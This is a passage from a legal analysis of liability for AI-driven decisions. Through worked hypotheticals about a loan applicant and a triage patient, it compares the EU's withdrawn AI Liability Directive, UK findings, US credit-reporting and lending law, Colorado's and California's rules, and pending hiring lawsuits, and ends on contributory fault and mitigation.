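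Górski's phrase goes too far for a case like Ana's. The figures alone do not prove a mistake, but she can use them to find the default, and the phone company's records can then show that it belongs to someone else. An explanation combined with an outside fact can prove that a decision was wrong. Górski's criticism is much stronger when every input is correct and the model itself is at fault. The patient then needs something to compare the ranking with, such as an independent doctor's opinion or the system's error rate for similar patients.

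The explanation may also misdescribe the model. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) argues that even the best explanation methods often give wrong, misleading or incomplete results. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) says that specialists have no dependable way to choose between two methods that disagree, and concludes that explanations alone are unlikely to settle causation. The lack of agreed standards also makes breach harder to prove, because a developer that never used these methods can argue that careful developers had no reason to trust them.

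But courts do not require perfect evidence. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that people are also notoriously inaccurate when they explain their own decisions afterwards. A sensible court would treat a post-hoc explanation like testimony from a fallible witness and ask whether other evidence supports it. For example, the developer could change the suspect input and rerun the model to show the court whether the ranking changes.

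Experts can sometimes show how a system behaves without an explanation from the company. In 2022 Australia's Federal Court ordered the hotel booking site Trivago to pay 44.7 million Australian dollars for misleading customers about room rates. According to ADM+S, the competition regulator's expert did not have full access to the ranking system but still produced compelling evidence that its behaviour did not match Trivago's advertising. However, the case concerned misleading conduct, and a regulator paid for the expert. A patient with a single wrong ranking has a much smaller budget and no pattern of results to show.

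*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how even good claims by such claimants often end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases.

### Damage

An explanation rarely proves how much someone lost, but it can change the figure. Suppose the bank's records show that with a correct score Ana would have qualified for its middle rate, not its cheapest one. The middle rate would have cost 40 euros a month more than the loan she applied for. Her loss is then 60 euros a month for 30 months, or 1,800 euros instead of 3,000.

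For the patient, an account of the software's ranking is no evidence of how large the loss was.

### When the explanation itself is careless

A wrong explanation can itself cause a loss. Suppose the bank tells Ana that she would have passed if she had paid off her car loan. She pays a 150-euro fee to repay it early and applies again, but the bank refuses her again. The explanation was wrong because the employee who wrote it had misread the software's output.

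English law can make someone liable for careless statements even when the only loss is financial. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a person who gives information can owe a duty to somebody who reasonably relies on it. The bank in that case escaped liability because it had disclaimed responsibility. Ana's bank addressed its statement to her, about her own application, and could expect her to act on it. According to Legal IT Insider, the Taskforce rejected the excuse that a chatbot wrote the explanation, so Ana's bank could not use it as a defence.

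The bank's best argument is that it did not volunteer to advise Ana, because the law required it to explain its decision. In 2006 the House of Lords held that a bank had not assumed responsibility to a creditor merely by receiving a court order it had to obey. The argument is stronger for a bare statement of reasons than for a recommendation. The bank had to tell Ana why it refused her, but it chose to advise her on what to do next, and a court could fairly require it to take reasonable care over that advice. A disclaimer might help the bank, but only if consumer law allowed it.

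A careless explanation that leads to a physical injury is easier to sue over, because the special obstacles to claims for financial loss do not apply. For example, a patient might be injured because a nurse relied on a false reason shown on a triage screen.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. O'Shaughnessy describes its two main parts. First, a court could order a company to disclose evidence such as documentation and logs if the claim was plausible and the disclosure was necessary and proportionate. Second, if the claimant proved that the defendant was at fault and a causal link was reasonably likely, the court could presume that link, and the defendant would have to disprove it.

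Suppose the hospital had ignored the developer's instruction to have a nurse review patients who take heart drugs. Under ordinary rules, the patient must prove that a review would have changed the ranking. Under the proposal, the court would have presumed this unless the hospital proved otherwise. The patient would still have had to show that the delay caused the injury.

The proposal also gave companies a legal reason to explain their systems. Chung and colleagues note that, for high-risk AI, a defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. Good documentation could therefore have returned the burden of proof to the claimant. Chung and colleagues expected companies to need detailed material, such as data sets and methods, so a short letter to an affected person would not have been enough. They worried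 that companies would spend heavily on explainability even if it made their systems no safer or more accurate.

The directive would probably have helped the patient more than Ana. It would have worked alongside each country's fault-based rules, so she would still have needed a national rule that compensated her kind of loss. She may also be able to prove causation without the directive, from the explanations and the records.

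National governments were reluctant from the start, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025)). The European Parliament was divided. In May its internal market committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15 and called it premature (Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). Two months later, the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). Claims based on fault therefore still depend on national law.

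The dispute returned to the Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal a mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back (S&D Group, *S&Ds on AI governance*). Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" and for which the manufacturer has to pay. According to Stanciuc, she wanted a new law to cover the testing and development of AI too. A few days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had argued that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

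On the other side, the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that supporters of more regulation were living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors. She considered the AI Act already a full rulebook. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but that governments had not agreed and were not expected to soon. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules cover some aspects of liability. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led the Parliament's work on the directive, had warned in 2025 that withdrawing it would create a "Wild West", so the division was not purely between left and right.

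Van Sparrentak's example is weak support for a new law, because the product liability directive already treats software that injures someone much as it treats an exploding charger. Benifei identified the real gap, which is that the AI Act gives the patient no general claim for compensation and the product liability rules do not normally cover a hospital that used the software carelessly. Kokalari's answer does not fill that gap, particularly since the amendments she helped to lead postponed the Act's high-risk rules. But Síkela's practical objection is hard to dismiss, because a revived proposal would need the support of the same governments.

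### The British findings on uncertain liability

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described UK law on AI as patchy and confused in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. It also found that opaque systems make it hard to know why a result occurred, and that people are often unaware that AI affected them. It called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and rules that place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

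Two months earlier, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce had concluded that existing law should be able to resolve most disputes. Both conclusions can be right, because the Taskforce considered how a court would decide a claim, while the committee considered whether people can obtain redress in practice. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Taskforce left out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities. Its conclusion therefore doesn't cover many of the cases in which a person would ask for an explanation.

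The committee's principle would not always favour the deployer. A developer is better placed to discover that its model fails for patients over 80, but a bank with a clear explanation in front of it may be best placed to catch a false default. The government has missed its deadline to answer the committee and has made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

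## United States laws that link disclosure to lawsuits or to immunity

Since 1970, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act has given people access to their credit files and restricted the lawsuits they can base on what they find there. None of the European laws now in force protects a company from a claim in return for explaining its decision. The Act is the best evidence that a law can give companies immunity in return for disclosure, but that immunity has large gaps.

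### The bargain in the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers "consumer reports", which are reports about a person that a consumer reporting agency, such as Equifax, compiles and others use to decide about credit, insurance, employment and similar matters. Under section 1681m, anyone who takes an adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report must notify the person. The notice must name the agency and explain the person's rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. If the decision used a credit score, the notice must also give the score and the main factors that hurt it. The duty applies whether software or an employee made the decision.

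The immunity is in section 1681h(e), which bars a consumer from bringing a claim "in the nature of defamation, invasion of privacy, or negligence" over the reporting of information if the claim is based on what a company disclosed under the Act (official text, GovInfo, 2024). The clause protects the agency, the user of the report (such as a bank) and the business that supplied the information (such as a phone company that reported an unpaid bill). It doesn't protect anyone who supplied false information with malice or wilful intent to injure the consumer.

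American courts have described this as a quid pro quo. Before 1970, people often could not see what a credit agency had written about them, so they had little to sue over. Once the files were open, each disclosure could have been used as evidence against the company that made it. But consumers gave up less than it might appear, because many of the barred claims would have failed anyway. Most states already protected credit agencies from defamation claims unless the agencies had acted with malice.

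Zary Marekh challenged the clause as unconstitutional. In *Marekh v. Equifax* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit said that the clause requires a consumer who sues on one of these three grounds to prove malice or wilful intent to injure. Courts commonly take malice to mean that the company knew the information was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. An agency that carelessly confuses two people with similar names has not acted with malice.

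The clause still allows claims under the Act itself. An agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and if it carelessly fails to, a consumer can recover her actual damages and lawyer's fees. If the failure was wilful, she can choose between her actual damages and a sum of $100 to $1,000, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 1681n*, and the court can add punitive damages. The Supreme Court has held that "wilful" includes reckless violations.

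Suppose Ana lives in the United States and loses 3,000 dollars because of the false default. She receives the bank's notice, orders her report and finds the mistake. Although she cannot sue the scoring company for ordinary negligence, she can sue it under the Act for careless procedures and claim the 3,000 dollars. That puts her in a better position than the English claimant who lost in *Smeaton v Equifax*.

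The immunity matters more if the phone company made the mistake. The Act lets Ana sue a supplier of information only in narrow circumstances, after she has used the dispute procedure, so losing the negligence claim may leave her with no claim against the company. Another part of the Act may also block the negligence claim. Since 1996 it has overridden some state laws on suppliers, and many courts read it as barring negligence claims against them whether or not anyone disclosed anything.

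Section 1681h(e) doesn't mention a developer that only sold the bank its software. If the program misread an accurate report, the developer would have to rely on other defences, such as the reluctance of American courts to award damages for pure economic loss in negligence.

Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to consumers after a coding error caused it to misreport their scores to lenders for three weeks in 2022 (Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*). The settlement does not establish that the claims would have won at trial, but Equifax evidently did not consider itself immune.

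### When no notice arrives

If the bank never sends Ana the notice, she may not learn about the default for months. Most courts would not let her sue the bank under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for failing to send it.

Consumers could bring such claims until Congress amended section 1681m in 2003. The amendment added subsection (h)(8), under which the Act's provisions on private lawsuits do not apply to a failure to comply with "this section", and only federal agencies can enforce the section. Subsection (h) is about a different notice, which lenders owe to people who get credit on worse terms because of their reports, so some judges thought Congress had abolished private suits only for that notice. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that "section" meant all of section 1681m, and most courts have taken the same view.

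The literal reading is hard to avoid, because Congress wrote "subsection" elsewhere when it meant only part of a section. Still, it is odd that a person can bring a private claim over a careless error in the report but usually not over a failure to send the notice that would have revealed it.

The Supreme Court also limited the notice duty in *Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007), a case about notices from before the amendment took effect. It held that an insurer owes a notice only if the report made the customer's price higher than it would have been without the report. GEICO owed one customer no notice because it had charged him the same price it would have charged if it had ignored his credit score, even though a better score would have earned him a lower price. An insurer therefore has to work out what it would have charged without the report before it knows whether it owes a notice.

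### Suing a lender over its reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, by contrast, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must identify what lowered her score, such as a recent default, rather than say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

An applicant can sue a lender that breaks any requirement of the Act, including this one. She can recover her actual damages, punitive damages of up to 10,000 dollars, and reasonable lawyer's fees. In a class action, punitive damages cannot exceed 500,000 dollars or 1 per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Federal agencies can also enforce the Act.

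Suppose the bank's silence delays Ana's discovery of the default by four months and costs her 400 dollars. Few lawyers would take a case for that sum alone, but the right to recover fees and the possibility of punitive damages make a lawsuit more practical. The limit on punitive damages in class actions has the opposite effect when the lender is small. If a lender worth 20 million dollars sent useless letters to 10,000 applicants, its punitive damages in a class action could not exceed 200,000 dollars, or 20 dollars per applicant.

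The Act gives lenders some protection, but only for following official rules. A lender that relies in good faith on an official regulation or interpretation is not liable for doing so, even if a court later rejects it. Regulation B also includes sample forms, and a lender that uses them properly meets the requirements for the form of the notice. Neither rule protects a lender that gives a false reason or prevents a separate claim that the refusal was discriminatory.

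The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the Act, published guidance in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. An agency can withdraw guidance much more easily than Congress can repeal the Act, but the applicant's right to sue comes from the Act.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only credit, so a rejected tenant or job applicant cannot use it. Selling software to a lender does not make a developer a lender.

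### Colorado's two attempts

In 2024, Colorado passed a general law on high-risk AI systems that required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that followed the Act's rules, including those on risk management and disclosure, was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

The presumption was much narrower than immunity in exchange for disclosure. An amending text from the Colorado General Assembly shows that it applied in enforcement actions by the attorney general, and the Act gave individuals no right to sue for breaches of the Act. A rejected job applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law would not have faced the presumption.

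Colorado never properly tested the Act. The same text moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged the Act in court. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the attorney general agreed not to enforce it until at least 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the case led to a stay of enforcement because a new law was likely to replace the Act, not because of any ruling on the merits.

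Colorado's governor signed the replacement law on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The new law drops the earlier requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments.

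Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that materially influences decisions about credit, work, housing, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. The law applies even when a human makes the final choice, so it covers decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Developers must give deployers information about the software's uses, training data and known limitations. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days.

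That description may not reveal why the decision went against the person. A bank could perhaps comply by writing that it used a credit score to assess the application. The person can then ask for the software's name and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. They can also ask for help correcting wrong data and for human review, but the deployer has to provide the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act would have required deployers to give the main reasons for the decision. Credit applicants in Colorado will still get better information under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

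Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The maximum penalty is 20,000 dollars per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, a company that can correct its breach generally gets 60 days to do so before enforcement, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Enforcement may be rare, since the legislature gave the state's law department only 46,190 dollars for 2026–27 to implement the law and assumed that this would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

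The new law contains no presumption of reasonable care. It provides that complying with it is not a defence to breaking any other law, and that using software does not excuse discrimination. It also preserves existing remedies, including product liability.

### How Colorado divides liability between companies

The new law's most important liability provisions concern discrimination claims under existing state law. Both the developer and the deployer can be liable, and the court must divide the fault between them. The developer is liable only if the software materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

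Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant 100,000 dollars and puts 40 per cent of the fault on the developer and 60 per cent on the employer. The law does not make either company liable for the other's share, though existing law might. If existing law does not and the developer is bankrupt, the applicant receives only 60,000 dollars. Under the GDPR's rule on joint responsibility, she could have collected the full 100,000 dollars from the employer.

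The law also restricts contracts that shift the cost. If the employer had promised to reimburse the developer for discrimination the developer itself caused, that promise would be void.

The new provisions give developers further protection if they disclose. Suppose an employer takes software that the developer sold for planning shifts and uses it to choose whom to dismiss. The developer is not liable for that use. If the developer also gave the employer the required documentation, it can rely on a contract that makes the employer pay its costs. The dismissed worker keeps any claim against the employer.

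A developer could not exploit the rule by documenting only a few harmless uses if its sales staff advertised other uses, because any one of the listed activities is enough.

The patient in Case B would gain little from Colorado's disclosure rules. For the most part, hospitals covered by the federal health privacy law only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. The rules also exempt medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. The patient could still sue for negligence or over a defective product, but would have to get the evidence another way.

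### A bill that would give developers immunity

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would link disclosure to immunity much more directly. It would protect an AI developer from civil lawsuits over errors its product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's design, training and performance, and the main instructions that govern its behaviour. It could withhold some trade secrets. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failures. A developer would lose the immunity if it did not keep this material up to date, or if it acted recklessly or fraudulently. The bill needs no regulator to enforce these conditions. A developer would raise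 the immunity in court, and the claimant could answer that the developer had not met the conditions.

The bill could change who bears the loss in Case B. Suppose the triage software qualified, a doctor relied on it, and the developer had fully disclosed its flaw in general terms. The developer would be immune. If a competent doctor could not have spotted the wrong ranking, the doctor would not have been negligent, and the patient would bear the whole loss of 40,000 dollars unless the hospital was at fault in some other way.

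Supporters can reasonably argue that doctors cannot use AI safely without this information, and that developers will publish more if it does not expose them to lawsuits. Doctors also have training, insurance and a direct duty to the patient. This argument is persuasive when the doctor can work around the disclosed weakness, but weak when the doctor cannot, because the disclosure then prevents no injuries and only removes a claim. The EU's product liability directive avoids that result because it does not treat a defective product as safe just because it carries a warning.

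The RISE bill also would not give the information to the patient, who would lose a claim in return for documents that are written for the doctor and do not explain the patient's ranking. The Fair Credit Reporting Act at least gives the consumer her own file in return for the claims she loses.

Some states have adopted more limited protections. According to Arnold & Porter, Utah amended its AI law in 2025 to narrow the disclosure requirements and add a safe harbour for companies that follow recognised compliance frameworks.

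### California's rules on automated decisions

In 2025, California adopted rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act for businesses that use software to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and health care. These businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. A business must tell people beforehand that it uses the software and must generally let them opt out, although it can often offer an appeal to a human instead. If a person asks, it must explain the software's logic and how it used the output to make a decision about them.

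This comes closer to the GDPR's explanation than Colorado's notice does. But the California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce it, and individuals cannot sue over a missing or useless explanation. The privacy act allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches, and its other provisions cannot be the basis for a claim under another law.

The act also exempts much of the data that federal credit reporting and financial privacy laws cover, so if Ana lived in California, she would still rely mainly on the federal statutes to find out why the bank refused her. The new rules should be more useful to someone rejected by an employer's software, because an explanation could supply evidence for a discrimination claim, and the rules don't give the employer immunity for providing it.

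### Suing the developer as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through systems supplied by Workday, a large human resources software company. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. He had no explanation of how the software worked, but one rejection had arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

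Federal discrimination laws mainly cover employers, and Workday was not the employer. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had not shown that it recruited candidates for its customers. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)).

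The theory depends on what the software does. A company whose software rejects applicants is much more like a recruiter working for the employer than a spreadsheet seller is. The seller has not taken over a customer's hiring just because the customer lists applicants in the spreadsheet. The European court reasoned similarly about lenders' reliance on SCHUFA's scores.

In March 2026 the court let claims of disparate impact proceed, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended to (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, 2026). In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted part of Workday's request to dismiss but allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and operates the software from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal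 Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The ruling could help applicants for jobs outside the state (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

No court has found that Workday discriminated. These rulings decide only which allegations the plaintiffs may try to prove. According to Mills, the Justice Department argued in a June memo that the federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with the main employment discrimination statute, and 14 state attorneys general responded in September that disparate impact claims remain valid. Individuals can still sue, but the memo makes federal agencies less likely to help them.

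### Treating hiring scores as credit reports

Eightfold AI's software assesses job applicants for large employers. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, filed in January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that these assessments are consumer reports and that Eightfold ignored the Fair Credit Reporting Act. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs say that the company collected data on more than a billion workers, scored applicants from zero to five and discarded low-ranked candidates before any human saw their applications. They object that the software worked in secret and do not allege that it was biased.

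If they are right, an employer would have to tell applicants about the report, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. These duties are in a different part of the Act from the adverse-action notice, so the ban on private suits in section 1681m does not cover them. Eightfold would also need reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate. If a court found wilful violations affecting 100,000 applicants, the minimum award of 100 dollars each would total 10 million dollars, even if nobody could prove that a better score would have led to a job.

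In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its software analyses information applicants provide, for the employers' own use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026)). The plaintiffs allege the opposite, and say that Eightfold used social media profiles, location data and online activity (Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)). The central question was still undecided in Mills's account of 1 October.

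The dispute over the data should matter a great deal. A company that only supplies a program for sorting the employer's own applications looks like an ordinary software developer, but if it adds information from elsewhere and sends back a score, it looks much more like a credit agency. Eightfold can also cite a 2022 ruling that a company's alleged scoring of shoppers to detect fraudulent returns fell outside the Act's definition, even though the scores allegedly used social media and purchase histories (Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022)). However, the Act expressly covers reports used for employment, so hiring scores fit the definition better than shoppers' scores do.

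The choice of court may also affect the outcome. The plaintiffs sued in a California state court, but the case moved to federal court, where they must show that the violation caused them concrete harm. One California appeal court has held that people suing under the Act in state court do not have to show such harm, but the state's appeal courts are divided on this question (Fliegel and Simons, 2026, *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*).

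### The features of a statute that move liability

| Law or bill | Who must disclose | Who can act on a failure to disclose | Effect of disclosure on other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, adverse-action notice | The user of the report | Federal agencies only, in most courts | Bars some claims based on the disclosed information, unless there was malice |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The applicant and federal agencies | None |
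| Colorado's 2026 law | The developer to the deployer, and the deployer to the person | The state attorney general | No defence for either company, but the developer may keep an indemnity against misuse |
| RISE Act bill | The developer to professionals and the public | The claimant, by contesting the immunity | Would bar many claims against the developer |
| California's rules | The business using the software | The state privacy agency and attorney general | None |

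A duty to disclose protects a company from other claims only if the statute contains a separate rule granting that protection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the RISE bill both contain one. The Act's immunity covers consumer reporting agencies, lenders and suppliers of data, but not software developers. The RISE bill would protect developers but leave doctors liable for their own negligence.

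A private right to sue exposes a company to more liability than a duty to give a detailed explanation does. The explanation California requires should be far more informative than a lender's short list of reasons, but a company that withholds it owes the applicant nothing for that failure. Fixed damages and lawyers' fees also matter because the loss from a single wrong decision is often too small or too uncertain to justify a lawsuit.

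Legal definitions affect developers most. Workday faces a trial only because a court thought it might be an agent, and Eightfold may be liable, depending on what "consumer report" means. Explanations can help claimants bring such cases by revealing whose software was used. Colorado's law should help directly, because it lets rejected applicants ask for the developer's name.

Colorado's new provisions also do not allow a court to assign part of the liability to the person who was discriminated against unless existing law already allows it. They do not specify how existing law should treat someone who received an explanation and did nothing.

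## Whether the person who received the explanation can be legally at fault

Suppose the bank tells Ana that it refused her because of an unpaid phone bill. She has never been a customer of that phone company, but she doesn't dispute the error and keeps paying the extra 100 euros a month. When the loan ends, she sues the scoring company for all 3,000 euros. The company will probably answer that much of this loss was her own fault.

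Its best argument is that Ana's compensation should fall because her carelessness caused part of the loss. On this view, people should avoid a loss when they can do so with little effort. Ana knew about the error once she had the letter, and writing to the scoring company would have taken her an hour, so doing nothing was careless.

The principle behind this argument is sound, because if claimants could always recover losses they could easily have avoided, Ana would have little financial reason to correct the record. But whether it succeeds depends on what the explanation revealed, what she could have done about it, whether that would have worked and which legal rule the company invokes.

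### Five separate rules

| Rule | What the defendant argues | Effect if the argument succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory fault | The claimant's carelessness helped cause the damage | The court reduces the award by her share |
| Mitigation | After the wrong, she failed to take reasonable steps to limit her loss | She cannot recover the loss those steps would have avoided |
| Consent | She agreed to what the defendant did | The conduct was lawful, so a claim that it was unlawful fails |
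| Assumption of risk | She knew about a danger and freely accepted it | She recovers nothing for harm from that danger |
| Time limit | She sued too late | The whole claim fails, however strong it was |

Only contributory fault and mitigation involve carelessness about the loss itself, and the two usually differ in timing. Ana's letter arrived after the bank had refused her and she had taken the expensive loan, so her inaction is a matter of mitigation. If the letter had arrived before she took the loan, and a phone call could have fixed the record that afternoon, the company could have argued contributory fault.

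Section 254 of the German Civil Code contains both rules and requires courts to weigh how far each side caused the damage. A German court can therefore divide an avoidable loss between Ana and the company, whereas an English court applying the mitigation rule would normally deduct all of it.

### What the explanation reveals

An explanation can be accurate and still give no hint of an error. Compare three things the bank might write to Ana:

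- "Your credit score was below our limit."
- "Your payment history lowered your score."
- "Your score fell because of an unpaid bill of 412 euros to a phone company in March 2025."

After reading the first explanation, Ana knows nothing about the default. The second might make her suspicious if she has always paid on time, but she may assume it refers to a late card payment she has forgotten. Only the third shows her the mistake, because she knows she never had such a bill.

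The company could reply that even a vague letter should have prompted her to ask for her file, which she can do for free. That is reasonable if she had other signs of trouble, such as three refusals in a month despite a good income. It is unconvincing after a single refusal, since most people a bank turns down have no reason to suspect that their file contains someone else's debt. It would also be odd to let a company benefit from its own vagueness. Nobody could have found an error from what Dun & Bradstreet first told CK, and the Bayreuth court awarded damages partly for that kind of uncertainty.

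Some errors stay hidden even in a detailed explanation. If every fact in Ana's file were correct but the scoring model gave too much weight to a recent change of address, she could read an accurate account of her score without learning that anything was wrong. To spot the error, she would need to know how often people with similar files repay their loans, and only the company has those figures.

A false explanation can lead the person who received it to look for the error in the wrong place. If a bank wrongly attributes its decision to her income, it could hardly criticise her for failing to check a phone bill it had not mentioned.

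### Whether she should have acted

For contributory fault and mitigation, it is enough that Ana failed to take reasonable care of her own interests, even if she broke no duty to anyone. She might argue, correctly, that the GDPR gives her a right to correct her data and imposes no duty to use it, but this does not help her much.

The better test is whether a reasonable person in her position would have written the letter. Suppose asking for a correction would take her three hours and have an 80 per cent chance of success. If 24 payments remained, a correction could save her 2,400 euros, so the request would be worth 1,920 euros on average, and doing nothing looks careless. If only two payments remained when she received the explanation, and the company usually rejected such requests, she might have a 10 per cent chance of saving 200 euros. The request would then be worth 20 euros on average,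 and few people would spend three hours on it.

Courts apply this arithmetic leniently to victims. Under English law, the defendant must show that the claimant acted unreasonably, and judges are reluctant to criticise her choices in detail when the defendant created the problem. If Ana wrote one polite letter, received no answer and gave up after two months, an English judge might well find that she had done enough.

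Some people could not have acted on the explanation, for example because the letter went to an old address, or because they were in hospital or could not read the language. The company would have to show that a reasonable person in those circumstances would still have acted. The GDPR requires the controller to communicate in clear and plain language, so a company that sends a 14-page technical document has little basis for blaming an ordinary borrower who missed the important sentence on page 9.

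The company's argument also leaves out that the company could have prevented the loss by comparing dates of birth before it recorded the default. Suppose most recipients ignore explanations, so that each error causes a loss of 3,000 euros, but courts make the company pay only 600. A check that costs 1,000 euros for every error it prevents would be well worth having, yet the company would save money by skipping it. Some borrowers may learn to read the letters once they know that inaction costs them money, but hardly anyone looks up the rules on damages before deciding whether to open a letter from a bank.

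### How much of the loss she could have avoided

Suppose Ana receives the explanation in month 4 of the loan. The scoring company normally has a month to deal with a correction request, and the bank then needs a few weeks to approve the cheaper loan. She could have switched by the end of month 6.

By then she had already paid 600 euros extra, and nothing she did after reading the letter could have prevented that. She may not recover all of the other 24 payments, worth 2,400 euros. If a court applies the mitigation rule in full, she recovers only the 600 euros. If a German court makes her bear a third of the avoidable loss, she loses 800 euros and recovers 2,200.

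If the expensive loan had carried an early repayment fee of 150 euros, switching would have saved her only 2,250 euros, so she should recover at least 750 euros.

The company must also show that a letter would have worked. If its own records show that it rejected every correction request that year, or if the bank had stopped offering the cheaper loan by month 6, her inaction made no difference and she should recover the full 3,000 euros.

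### What courts have decided about GDPR claims

Article 82 of the GDPR does not mention contributory fault. National courts can probably still apply their own rules to reduce compensation for a loss the claimant could easily have avoided, provided that they don't make compensation excessively difficult to get. EU law leaves much of the calculation of damages to these courts, and such a loss is not entirely the controller's doing. A claimant could argue against any reduction by citing Recital 146, which says that people should receive full and effective compensation.

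In December 2024 the higher regional court in Schleswig, Germany, treated the defence as available in principle. Someone had tampered with an invoice that a company emailed to a customer, so the customer's payment went to a stranger's account. According to IHK Saarland, a German chamber of commerce, the customer still owed the price but had a claim for damages under Article 82 and did not have to pay again.

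The court thought the company should have used end-to-end encryption because so much money was at stake. The German trade magazine Website Boosting (2025) reports that the forged email differed in design and colour from earlier ones, but that the court did not consider the customer careless for missing this. 2B Advice's *Manipulated invoice via hacked e-mail* (2025) confirms that the court considered and rejected contributory fault under section 254.

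A similar dispute in Karlsruhe involved much clearer warning signs. The business that had paid the forged invoice lost because it could not prove that the seller's security had caused the fraud. In lecture slides on the case, the lawyer Lapp (2024) also lists signs of the buyer's carelessness. The email addressed the buyer formally, although the two sides normally wrote informally, and it contained a nonsensical sentence. The invoice gave two different bank accounts.

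These cases suggest how a German court might treat an explanation. A phrase such as "payment history" resembles the changed colours in the Schleswig case, which an ordinary person can easily overlook. An unpaid bill from a company Ana has never dealt with is closer to the nonsensical sentence in the Karlsruhe case. This is an inference, since neither case concerned an explanation of an automated decision, and a business buyer may have to be more alert than a consumer.

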